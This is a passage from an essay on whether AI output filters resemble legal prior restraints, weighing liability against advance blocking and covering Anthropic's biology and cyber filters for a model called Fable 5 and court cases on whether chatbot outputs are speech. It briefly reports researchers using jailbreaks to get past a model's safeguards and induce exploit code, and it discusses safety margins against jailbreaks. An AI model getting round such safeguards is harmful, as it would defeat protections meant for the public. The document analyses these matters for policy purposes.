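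The first condition is who knows more about the risks. If the company does, it makes sense to let it choose its own precautions and pay for the harm when they fail. If officials know more, they should write the rules. Ability to pay also matters, because a firm with $10 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $10 million or $1 billion. A firm may also never be sued, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to it. The last condition is administrative cost. Courts spend money mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful firms as well as careless ones.

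Shavell compared liability with regulation, which is slightly different from comparing later remedies with filters, because a company that fears a lawsuit may install a filter without being ordered to. His conditions therefore help decide whether the state should require blocking or can rely on the threat of damages to produce sensible precautions.

The case for requiring developers to block outputs in advance is strongest when AI could help someone make a biological weapon. An epidemic could cost more than any company owns, and the person who started it might be dead, unknown or working for a foreign state. Investigators might identify the pathogen but never find the chat in which someone got help with it. Developers know what their models can do, while intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to make weapons, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. Supervision costs money,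 but only a few companies make models capable of giving this kind of help.

The choice between blocking outputs and remedying harm afterwards is harder for cyberattacks. Attackers often work from abroad and hide their identities, so suing them is usually pointless. The harm ranges from a lost morning at one office to the failure of a power grid, and a large AI company could pay for the lost morning but perhaps not for the grid failure. Officials also have trouble writing a good rule, because a thief and the engineer who repairs the software may both ask a model to find the same flaw. The company that sees the requests probably knows more than officials do about telling the two people apart.

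For defamation, liability is usually a better remedy than blocking. Suppose a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a dentist. The dentist knows the story is false, but a regulator or a filter probably wouldn't catch it. The dentist can also identify the company, and the company can pay damages. Liability fails if the story appears only in private conversations, because the dentist may lose patients without ever learning why.

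Bad advice calls for a mixture of rules in advance and remedies afterwards. A user who loses $80 by following a chatbot's wrong tax advice knows where the advice came from, and the company could easily repay the loss. But few people will sue for $80, so the company escapes most of the cost of its mistakes. A regulator could write sensible rules about a few well-understood dangers, such as drug doses, but it could not foresee every kind of bad advice. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing medicine or tax would deprive people of a great deal of good advice.

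In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation is always better. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters less when injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they have obeyed every AI regulation, and he rejects the claim that liability alone is enough.

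### A rule for adding a filter

In practice, then, a company or a legislature usually has to decide whether to add a filter to remedies that already exist. A simple comparison of costs helps. For an average request, the filter is worth adding if

h·d·(1−r)·L > (1−h)·f·c + k

The left side is the loss that the filter prevents, where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and L is the loss that a harmful request would cause if there were no remedies. Existing remedies deter or repair a share r of that loss, so only the rest counts as a benefit of the filter. The right side is the cost of the filter, where f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, c is the cost of each wrongly blocked request, and k is the running cost per request.

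The following figures are invented. A service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful (h = 1 in 10,000). Its filter catches 90 of them (d = 0.9) and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests (f = 0.01), or 9,999. Each wrong block costs the user $1, each harmful answer would cause a $500 loss, and the filter costs nothing to run.

If remedies cover 80% of the loss (r = 0.8), the filter saves the remaining $100 on each of the 90 requests it catches. It saves $9,000 ($0.009 per request) but costs users $9,999 (about $0.010 per request), so it isn't worth having. If remedies achieve nothing (r = 0), it saves $45,000 ($0.045 per request), far more than it costs. The filter breaks even when remedies cover about 78% of the loss. A filter that wrongly blocked only 0.8% of harmless requests would be worth having even if remedies covered 80%.

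Irreparable harm brings r close to zero, and a catastrophe makes L enormous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one biology question in ten billion would lead to a disaster costing $20 billion, and that no remedy would help. Blocking every biology question would save an average of $2 per question and cost $1. The rule can justify closing a whole subject even when almost nobody asking about it means any harm. But nobody has good data on probabilities this small, and someone who thought the true figure was one in a trillion would put the saving at two cents and let every question through.

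The formula also leaves out several things. It counts the loss as prevented whenever the filter catches a request, although the person may reword the question or get the same help elsewhere. The most dangerous users probably try hardest to get past the filter, so the 10% that it misses may do more than 10% of the damage. The formula also adds together losses to different people, so sparing a biologist a lost afternoon can offset part of a stranger's death. And it treats a certain loss of $1 million as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion, although many people would pay extra to avoid the larger loss, especially if they could not recover from it.

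An answer about vaccines may benefit people who never asked the question, so c is easy to underestimate if it covers only the user's inconvenience. The formula has no term for the privacy people lose when a filter reads every message, or for Llansó's objection that speech should not need permission. It also favors a filter that comes out ahead by only a tenth of a cent. An American court would not accept so small a margin from a government, which must meet the heavy burden that the justices applied in 1971. The rule is therefore more useful to a company choosing its own filter than to a legislature that wants to impose one.

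### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions

Anthropic faced this kind of choice when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It decided to block almost all biology questions and send them to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports tests indicating that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Warren had a similar worry about the medium-sized country. Anthropic also argued that harmless and harmful work in biology often look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Skilled attackers can therefore present a weapons project as ordinary research. Because misuse might be catastrophic, Anthropic preferred to block far too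 much.

The company could instead have held the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. A broad block let people in other fields use the model immediately, and biologists still got some answer from the fallback. In terms of the formula, Anthropic thought L was very large and r very small, and it used the fallback to reduce c. It knew biologists would be frustrated, and it narrowed the filter considerably in August. Even then, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

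In cybersecurity, too, Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why it blocks them. Classifiers make mistakes, so a filter that blocks only what looks dangerous will miss some dangerous requests. Users also find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, but many of these get only slightly past the filter. If the margin is wide, those jailbreaks reach only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

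On November 30, 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In June, Anthropic had used a broad filter to avoid delaying a release, but this time it accepted the delay. Amodei separately announced the same day that Anthropic would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the training delay was meant mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted it.

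In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wants governments to have some of the power that Anthropic has used on itself. He wrote in June that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A law to that effect would be a form of licensing, which courts might treat as a prior restraint.

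### Claims of catastrophe that outsiders cannot check

One objection is that anyone can make a claim of catastrophe that very few people can test. In the *Progressive* case, the Secretary of State swore that publication would "irreparably impair" national security. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported the government, said that the article contained design ideas missing from the public literature. In an affidavit reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists on the other side noted that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public sources.

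Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but concluded that it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He remarked that wise and patriotic people could reach opposite conclusions about the article. He decided the matter on the disparity of risk, which did not require him to know who was right about the physics. The weakness of this argument is that even a poorly supported claim seems to justify a block if a mistake in one direction could mean annihilation. Burger's discount for improbability is supposed to prevent this, but a judge can apply it only if somebody can estimate the probability.

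The American government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which EFF criticised, show how wrong such an estimate can be. They followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and induced the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. If those tests were sound, the government had caused customers everywhere to lose access for more than two weeks because of help that was already easy to get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government lifted the restrictions.

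Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easy it is to find. The comparison with existing tools is especially useful because outsiders with access to several models can repeat it.

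Anthropic's claims about biology are harder to check. A complete test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would require somebody to try to make one, and a detailed report of a partial test might help an attacker. The public must therefore rely heavily on the company's assessments. White worried in 1971 that sealed documents would prevent anyone from learning what counted as a grave danger, and secret test results create the same problem.

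Postponing a product normally costs a company money, though some people suspect that AI companies benefit from making their products sound dangerous. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after Amodei announced the November measures, but one morning's share price is poor evidence of anyone's motives. At the time, industry insiders were also passing around an unconfirmed rumour that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which some experts thought overblown.

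Supporters of blocking reply that if they had to prove a catastrophe before acting, they would have to wait for one. This is a good reason not to demand the certainty that Brennan did, but they still need to produce evidence. Researchers can measure whether a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and independent evaluators can examine results that are too sensitive to publish. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including SecureBio and METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. The evaluators' judgement would carry more weight than the company's, provided they are free to say publicly when they think a block is unnecessary.

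Warren's argument also assumes that people can undo a mistaken block. Often they can: Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within about two months, and *The Progressive* eventually published its article. But if a filter delays research on a drug by a year, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived, and loosening the filter later will not help them.

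## The case that timing is not what matters

People who distrust advance blocking and people who want it for catastrophic risks both assume it matters greatly whether the law acts before or after someone speaks. In the early 1980s three American law professors, John Jeffries, William Mayton and Martin Redish, argued that judges had drawn the line between the two in the wrong place. Jeffries and Mayton thought a vague criminal law could silence far more people than a court order against one book. Redish cared most about whether a judge had held a full hearing first.

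All three wrote about limits on government. A court could use their arguments to decide whether a legislature may require AI companies to filter outputs or pay for harm, but the arguments apply only by analogy to a company that sets its own filter.

### Court orders and criminal laws

In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), Jeffries accepted the old objection to licensing but disputed that a judge's injunction is equally bad. Under a criminal law, a bookseller who stocks a novel that might be obscene has to guess what a court will think, and he may go to prison if he guesses wrong. Under an injunction, a judge tells him which book to stop selling, and he risks punishment only if he carries on. The injunction may well suppress less speech, because it binds only his shop, while the criminal law also worries every other bookseller in the state.

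Jeffries concluded that the real concern was overbreadth, and that judges should give up prior restraint as a separate category. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, similarly considers breadth and vagueness the trouble with the Minnesota order in *Near*. In his view, an order against one false accusation would have left Near free to print everything else. Volokh (2022), in *Anti-Libel Injunctions*, likewise treats an order not to libel a particular person as a narrower version of a criminal libel law.

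The U.S. Supreme Court had compared injunctions and prosecutions in much the same way in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). A New York law let city officials ask a judge to ban the sale of obscene printed matter, and it entitled the seller to a quick trial and a decision within two days of its end. In September 1954, officials used the law against the sellers of booklets called "Nights of Horror". The judge found the booklets "dirt for dirt's sake" and ordered their destruction, but he refused to ban later issues he had not seen.

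The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the phrase prior restraint "is not a self-wielding sword" and that judges had to look at what a law did in practice. He compared the New York sellers with a California man whose obscenity conviction the Court upheld on the same day. The Californian got sixty days in jail, a $500 fine and two years' probation on condition that he avoided obscenity. The New York sellers lost only the booklets that the judge had examined.

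*Kingsley* gives little support to filters, however. The sellers had been offering the booklets for several weeks before officials went to court, so the judge was removing known publications rather than screening unseen ones. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, objected that the law put the book on trial instead of the seller, even though the same book might have different effects in different settings. A classifier has the same limitation when it evaluates a question about poison without information about who asked it.

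### Why Mayton preferred injunctions

Mayton thought the presumption against injunctions actually harmed free speech. The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish false and malicious writings against the government, and in 1799 a congressional committee defended it on the ground that it imposed no previous restraint. Madison called this kind of distinction between preventing publication and punishing it a "mockery". Mayton believed modern judges were making the same mistake as the committee.

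His argument begins with the vagueness of laws against speech. Anyone can tell whether a campaign donation exceeds $1,000, but whether a speech incites people, or a film is obscene, depends on how it affects somebody's mind. Cautious people therefore avoid speech that might be illegal. The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, plus the cost of defending a case they might win. A bookseller can also avoid the risk at little expense, by replacing *Playgirl* with *Cosmopolitan*. Nobody prosecutes him for magazines he never stocked, so no judge considers whether they were lawful.

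Officials can exploit this. In Atlanta around 1980, a district attorney brought so many obscenity cases that distributors could no longer afford to defend themselves. Whatever a jury might have decided, they agreed to drop the publications he disliked in return for the dismissal of some forty pending charges. A North Carolina sheriff announced that he considered every film obscene unless it was recommended for general audiences, and threatened to arrest anyone who showed the rest. Local cinemas complied until their revenue fell, then went to court and won.

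Mayton next compared how much work each method requires of the government. An injunction requires a lawsuit for each publication, with the burden on the state, whereas a criminal law frightens everyone after a few prosecutions. Officials who want broad, everyday censorship will therefore choose criminal law anyway, and judges who make injunctions even harder to get push them further towards the method that suppresses more lawful speech. Mayton wanted judges to reverse the ranking and treat criminal laws as the greater threat to speech.

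The usual reply came from the law professor Alexander Bickel, who said that a criminal statute "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. Mayton agreed about the freeze but said it covers only the people and words named in the order. His own evidence, however, includes the *New York Times*, which announced during the Pentagon Papers dispute that it would obey an injunction but not an ambiguous espionage law. For a publisher that bold, the injunction suppressed more than the statute did. Mayton was thinking mostly of timid speakers and Emerson of bold ones, and neither had figures for how much speech each group gives up.

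Hunter (1982), in *Toward a Better Understanding of the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, replied that Mayton's conclusion did not follow from his premises. One gap is that an injunction spares the bookseller from guessing only if it replaces the threat of prosecution. New York added its injunction law to a criminal law that stayed in force, so sellers had to fear both injunctions and prosecution. Mayton cites a better design from the federal Commission on Obscenity and Pornography, which proposed in 1970 that prosecutors first obtain a civil ruling on doubtful material, with penalties only for sales made after the ruling.

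### A penalty that took lawful films

If timing is a poor guide, judges who rely on it are likely to accept some punishments too readily. *Alexander v. United States* is the critics' best example. Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota. A jury found seven of the items he sold obscene and convicted him of obscenity and racketeering. The trial judge sent him to prison and ordered him to forfeit his businesses and millions of dollars in profits. The government destroyed the stock, including many books and films that no jury had found obscene. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Alexander v. United States*, he claimed that this was a prior restraint.

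The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Alexander v. U.S.* (1993), rejected that claim because accepting it would undermine the "time-honored distinction" between forbidding future speech and penalising past speech. The government had taken the property because of its link to past crimes, regardless of what the books and films contained. Alexander could open another shop the next day with other money. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the government had set out to destroy an entire business that dealt in speech, along with all its lawful titles.

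The sellers in *Kingsley* lost only the booklets that a judge had condemned, while Alexander lost his whole business, including lawful films. Anyone who judges a rule by how much lawful expression it suppresses will find *Alexander* more troubling, though the Court's doctrine treats injunctions with more suspicion. The Court did send the case back for a lower court to consider whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine, but that inquiry concerns the owner's punishment, not his customers' loss of access to lawful films.

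### Orders made before a full hearing

Redish thought that timing mattered in one narrow respect. In *The Proper Role of the Prior Restraint Doctrine in First Amendment Theory* (1984), he started from the fact that the state may suppress unprotected expression by one method or another. The danger is that the state will suppress protected expression by mistake, and the best safeguard is a full and fair hearing before an independent judge. A licensing official or a temporary injunction stops people from speaking before that hearing, while a permanent injunction comes after it. Redish would therefore condemn restraints imposed without a full hearing, unless the need was compelling, and treat a permanent injunction much like any other penalty.

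Some judicial language supports him. In a 1973 decision that Mayton quotes, the U.S. Supreme Court said the "special vice" of a prior restraint is that it suppresses communication "before an adequate determination" that the First Amendment does not protect it. Courts traditionally refused to issue injunctions against libel, but Ardia, a law professor who examined the practice in 2013, found that this rule may no longer hold. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Issuing Injunctions in First Amendment Cases*, he favours injunctions against some false statements about private matters once a court has fully tried the case.

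Under that approach, the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud could win at trial and then get an order against repeating the accusation. The order might suppress less speech than a huge damages award, which could scare the company into refusing every question about a named person's crimes. The company might still block too much, for example every mention of the dentist's name, so the judge would have to word the order carefully.

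The collateral bar rule is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who equates injunctions with criminal laws. Under this rule, a person who disobeys an injunction cannot defend himself by arguing that it was invalid. In April 1963 an Alabama judge, without hearing the other side, forbade civil rights leaders including Martin Luther King Jr. to march in Birmingham without a permit. They marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their punishment for contempt, ruling that they could not argue the order was unconstitutional because they had not first asked a court to lift it. The Court left open a possible exception for transparently invalid orders.

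One of the marchers, Fred Shuttlesworth, was also convicted under the city's permit law for the Good Friday march. Two years after *Walker*, the Court overturned that conviction because the permit law was unconstitutional, and said that people may ignore such a law "with impunity". The law's invalidity had not protected him in *Walker*, because there he had defied a court order enforcing it.

A state could fix this by abolishing the bar rule for speech or limiting it to orders that follow a full trial. Mayton saw no problem with the rule after a trial but agreed that it was worrying for temporary orders. He thought the Court had reduced the danger by requiring that such orders be brief and that judges normally hear both sides. The danger may be greater in practice. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *When contempt of court is deserved* reports that a press freedom group recorded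 eleven prior restraints in 2023, the most since its count began in 2017, and argues that news goes stale during slow appeals.

The bar rule could bind an AI company too. If a judge ordered it to stop answering a class of questions, it would normally have to obey until it got the order lifted. If a statute imposed the same ban, the company could keep answering and challenge the statute when prosecuted. Its users would probably have no say in either case.

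### Preventing a wrong and condemning it

Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, find a moral difference between prevention and punishment that does not depend on how much speech each suppresses. They imagine a button that painlessly makes an attacker lose interest in one assault. Most people would press it. But people might hesitate over a button that prevented every assault. One reason is overbreadth. Canadian law defines assault as deliberate touching without consent, so this second button would also stop a comforting hug.

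A second reason would remain even if the rule fitted its purpose perfectly. Prevention removes the option of breaking a rule, while punishment leaves people free to break it and publicly condemns the act afterwards. The public then has to decide whether the condemnation is deserved, and sometimes it decides that the rule was wrong. Rosa Parks broke a rule when she refused to give up her bus seat, and her refusal helped to discredit it. If officials could have made her refusal impossible, they would also have prevented the argument about segregation. Chiao and Harel conclude that it is sometimes good for people to act wrongly, even if it isn't good for the people they wrong.

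Punishment can also strengthen a sound rule, since a trial for hate speech may remind people why they object to such speech. The two scholars are wary of this benefit, because punishing people to obtain it can amount to sacrificing individuals to build public feeling.

They weigh the chance to revise rules against three more practical matters. Advance prevention works better when a rule can precisely separate harmful speech from harmless speech. It is more attractive when a missed case does much more damage than a wrongful block, as with posts urging someone to kill himself. It is less troubling when the facts are easy to establish, because a public hearing then adds little. The volume of online speech also favours automated rules, since no tribunal could hear every dispute.

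Chiao and Harel conclude that advance prevention best suits "tightly specified, high-stakes expressive acts, subject to stable and widely agreed upon norms". Sexual images of children meet these conditions fairly well, but "misinformation" meets them badly. Even with images of children, mistakes happen: Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Chiao and Harel suggest imagining that people whose views are very different from one's own have taken over the filter.

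They give the four considerations no fixed weights, which matters when the considerations conflict. They were writing about social media, but Anthropic's original biology filter for Fable 5 shows the difficulty. The stakes were high, and nearly everyone agrees that people should not make biological weapons. But the filter blocked almost all biology questions, so it was far from tightly specified. The four considerations don't determine how much imprecision high stakes can justify, so someone has to make that judgment.

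### Two routes to the same AI filter

Suppose a legislature worries that chatbots will explain which household cleaners give off poisonous gas. It could order companies to filter such questions, which would impose a small but certain loss on many users. Or it could make a company pay whenever an answer helps a poisoner. The company would then risk a large loss, and it might install the same filter to protect itself.

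For example, suppose a company answers a million of these questions a year and earns one cent from each, or $10,000 in total. It estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of having to pay $50 million in damages, which averages $50,000 a year, so blocking every question is cheaper for the company. But if each answer is worth $1 to the person who asks, users lose $1 million a year to prevent harm that averages $50,000, assuming the damages match the harm. The company bears little of that loss unless many users cancel their subscriptions.

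The two laws have the same result for the person with the headache. A judge who presumed the filtering order invalid but readily upheld the liability law would miss most of what the second law does. This supports Jeffries and Mayton, provided companies do respond to liability this way.

The arguments of Redish, Mayton and Jeffries would make judges more suspicious of vague liability, but they do not imply that governments should be freer to require filters. A classifier does not give users the hearing that Redish thought essential. No judge reviews each block, which was Mayton's complaint about self-censorship, and a badly drawn filter is overbroad in the way that concerned Jeffries.

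The liability law also gives companies more choice than the filtering order, which requires all of them to block. One company might decide that it can safely tell users which cleaners not to mix, while another blocks the subject. Each has a reason to improve its filter, because it earns money from every harmless question it can answer safely. A detailed filtering order might instead lock companies into a poor method.

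Counting blocked answers also leaves out the lost chance to break a rule openly and contest it. Shuttlesworth could march first and defend the march later, but a chatbot user cannot obtain a forbidden answer to defend unless he gets around the filter, and people who manage that often have reason to keep quiet. A company could defy a filtering law and challenge it in court, but it has little reason to take that risk for questions that earn a cent each. Under a liability law, a company that answers may at least end up before a judge who can examine a real answer and its consequences, though that case never arises if every company filters first.

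Few people would want a test case about nerve gas, but an open challenge is more valuable where people still disagree about the rule, such as what a chatbot may tell a teenager about sex or how harshly it may mock a religion. Competition can preserve some of that disagreement, since customers can compare a strict chatbot with a permissive one. But this competition depends on internet providers and payment companies being free to serve the permissive firms too, as Chiao and Harel point out about social media.

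## The case that prior restraint law does not fit AI outputs

Some lawyers argue that blocking an AI output is not comparable to censoring a speaker, because a chatbot's answer is nobody's speech. On their view, a government that orders a company to block an answer does not have to meet the heavy burden that the Supreme Court applied in the Pentagon Papers case. This dispute concerns what legislatures and judges may legally order, and it makes no legal difference to filters that companies choose to run.

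### Who is speaking when a chatbot answers

ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein use this example to ask whose expression such an answer could be.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib considers whose speech an AI output could be. He rules out the developer because it built a system that can produce almost any statement, including ones its staff would reject. He also rules out the user, who wants an answer he does not already have. If a person had answered the question, nobody would call the answer the user's speech. The model itself has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it, so if none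 of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

Salib still leaves the First Amendment some role. Courts protect things that help people speak, such as listening and loudspeakers, but less strictly than speech itself. They often apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict expression no more than that interest requires. Salib and his two co-authors agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would fail.

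He worries that if safety laws had to pass the strictest tests, legislators would write them too narrowly to prevent a catastrophe. This worry explains why the question matters to him, but it isn't evidence that his answer is correct.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that users have little or no First Amendment right to receive what a language model produces. They reason that speech requires intention, and that a system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word intends nothing. They limit the claim to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and they accept that a developer who directs a model towards a particular message may be speaking. They also accept that, if they are wrong, a licensing rule for models or a ban on models telling users how to build a bomb might be a prior restraint.

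If a state ordered chatbots not to discuss cleaning products, Salib would let the person with the headache object, under a lenient test, that the state had stopped him from learning which ones to keep apart, but Atkinson and colleagues would leave him with almost no objection.

### The rights of makers, users and readers

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, does find that people speak through the model. Developers choose the training data, adjust the model's behaviour and add safeguards. Some try hard to avoid hate speech, while others advertise an "uncensored" model. Volokh compares them to a publisher who sets a newspaper's direction and leaves the articles to reporters. According to Salib, an earlier essay by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also suggested that many common outputs are their creators' speech. The comparison with a publisher fits some outputs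 better than others. A developer that trains its model not to take sides on abortion has made a choice about those answers, but it has probably made no choice about the model's answers on rootworms.

Users speak through chatbots too, as when they ask for a draft, edit it and publish it. Volokh likens the chatbot to a video camera, which courts have protected because people use it to make speech. Cass Sunstein treats outputs as the user's own speech. He reasons that if the government forbids material that somebody made with AI, it is regulating a person, and it is "not relevant that AI generated the text". This reasoning fits a campaigner who has a chatbot polish a leaflet, but it fits the question about cleaners badly, because the person asking isn't telling anybody anything.

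Volokh thinks the strongest ground for protecting AI outputs is probably the reader's interest. Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights himself. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing abortion or climate change would keep people from arguments that might persuade them. Volokh would therefore apply the ordinary free speech rules to AI outputs, including the rules on prior restraint and exceptions such as defamation.

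Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, cites a series of Supreme Court cases to support the reader's right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office was holding back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it, and the Court struck down even this small burden. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court would not let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold concludes that a state cannot get around the reader's right by making the AI company withhold the answer.

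*Lamont* shows that readers can have rights even when the speaker has none, since the Constitution did not protect editors in Beijing. But those editors were people with something to say, so the case does not decide whether readers keep that right when nobody composed the text. Atkinson and colleagues deny that they do. The government can also override the reader's right. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court recognised that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but did not make the government let him into the country. Barthold admits that this case helps neither side much.

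Even so, Volokh and Barthold have the better argument about readers. A ban on chatbots discussing abortion would keep people from reading arguments about it, whether or not anyone intended each sentence. Salib's approach also protects listening, so he mainly disagrees with them about how strict the test should be.

Barthold also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. On this view, an AI company makes the same kind of editorial choice when it picks training data and designs guardrails. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Three other justices had similar doubts. Barthold considers Barrett's approach legally wrong and unworkable.

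At least one trial judge has since been reluctant to extend First Amendment protection to automated choices. In August 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend a California law on personalised feeds. He held that the companies challenging the law, including YouTube, TikTok and Meta, had not shown that it was likely to infringe their First Amendment rights. The order concerns feeds of other users' posts, so it is only indirect evidence of how a judge would treat a chatbot.

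### Weights, services and outputs

People who argue about whether "AI" is speech often mean different things by "AI". They may mean the model weights, which are a file of numbers, the service, which is a model running on a company's computers that customers use through an account, or an output, which is a single answer. A government can restrict any of these, and the argument that it is censoring somebody is different for each.

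Several lawyers debated the weights in 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) responds to civil liberties groups who thought export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. The groups cited the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student in the 1990s who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper about it. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, holding that prior restraint doctrine protected source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled, but other judges still cite the reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code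 is expressive but, as Atkinson and colleagues point out, applied only intermediate scrutiny because the export rule was about what the code did.

Rozenshtein argues that people don't use a model's weights to explain ideas to each other. The weights are a list of several billion numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and they exist to make a computer do something. He borrows a comparison from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who says that giving someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works but doesn't turn the padlock into speech.

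Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replied that a digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it. He argues that a language model's weights are a curated representation of human writing. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and he sees that difference as the result of an editor's choice. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size or distribution of language models. He would be more lenient towards laws about the algorithms that run them, and he thinks courts could uphold a ban on AI-generated instructions for making illegal drugs.

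Paradis is right that the test cannot be whether people can read the weights, because a music CD would fail it. But decoding a digital photograph reproduces the scene somebody photographed, whereas weights can produce a new text for every prompt. This makes weights more like a machine than a record of anyone's message, even if the choices made in creating them were expressive.

Rozenshtein accepts that users may have rights too. A government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read the file on the disc, and a limit on weights might be unlawful if it kept people from using a model. Most people, however, use models through a company's servers, so a ban on publishing weights would not stop them from asking about cleaners. By contrast, the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut customers off from the service, although Anthropic had never published the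 weights. *Lamont* would help those customers more than Bernstein's case would.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or to take precautions against them. The three professors thought courts should uphold it even if it kept some models off the market. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

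The comparison is weakest for a single written answer. A fire endangers the forest whatever the protesters mean by it. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous because someone can read and follow them, so it is hard to argue that a rule against them is unrelated to what they communicate. Code that a computer can run to attack a hospital is more like the fire. The professors also argue that courts have allowed restrictions on some very dangerous speech, such as speech that forms part of a crime or gives material help to foreign terrorists. That argument might cover the nerve gas instructions, but not most answers about bathroom cleaners.

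### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Another way to avoid the speech question is to treat the chatbot as a product. A court can then ask whether its design was defective, as it would with a ladder, without judging any ideas.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

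Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, relying partly on a case in which a beer vendor had challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who were not allowed to buy the beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbots' words were speech. It compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that the company had to explain how the two were alike and had not done so. Citing Barrett's doubts in *Moody*, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

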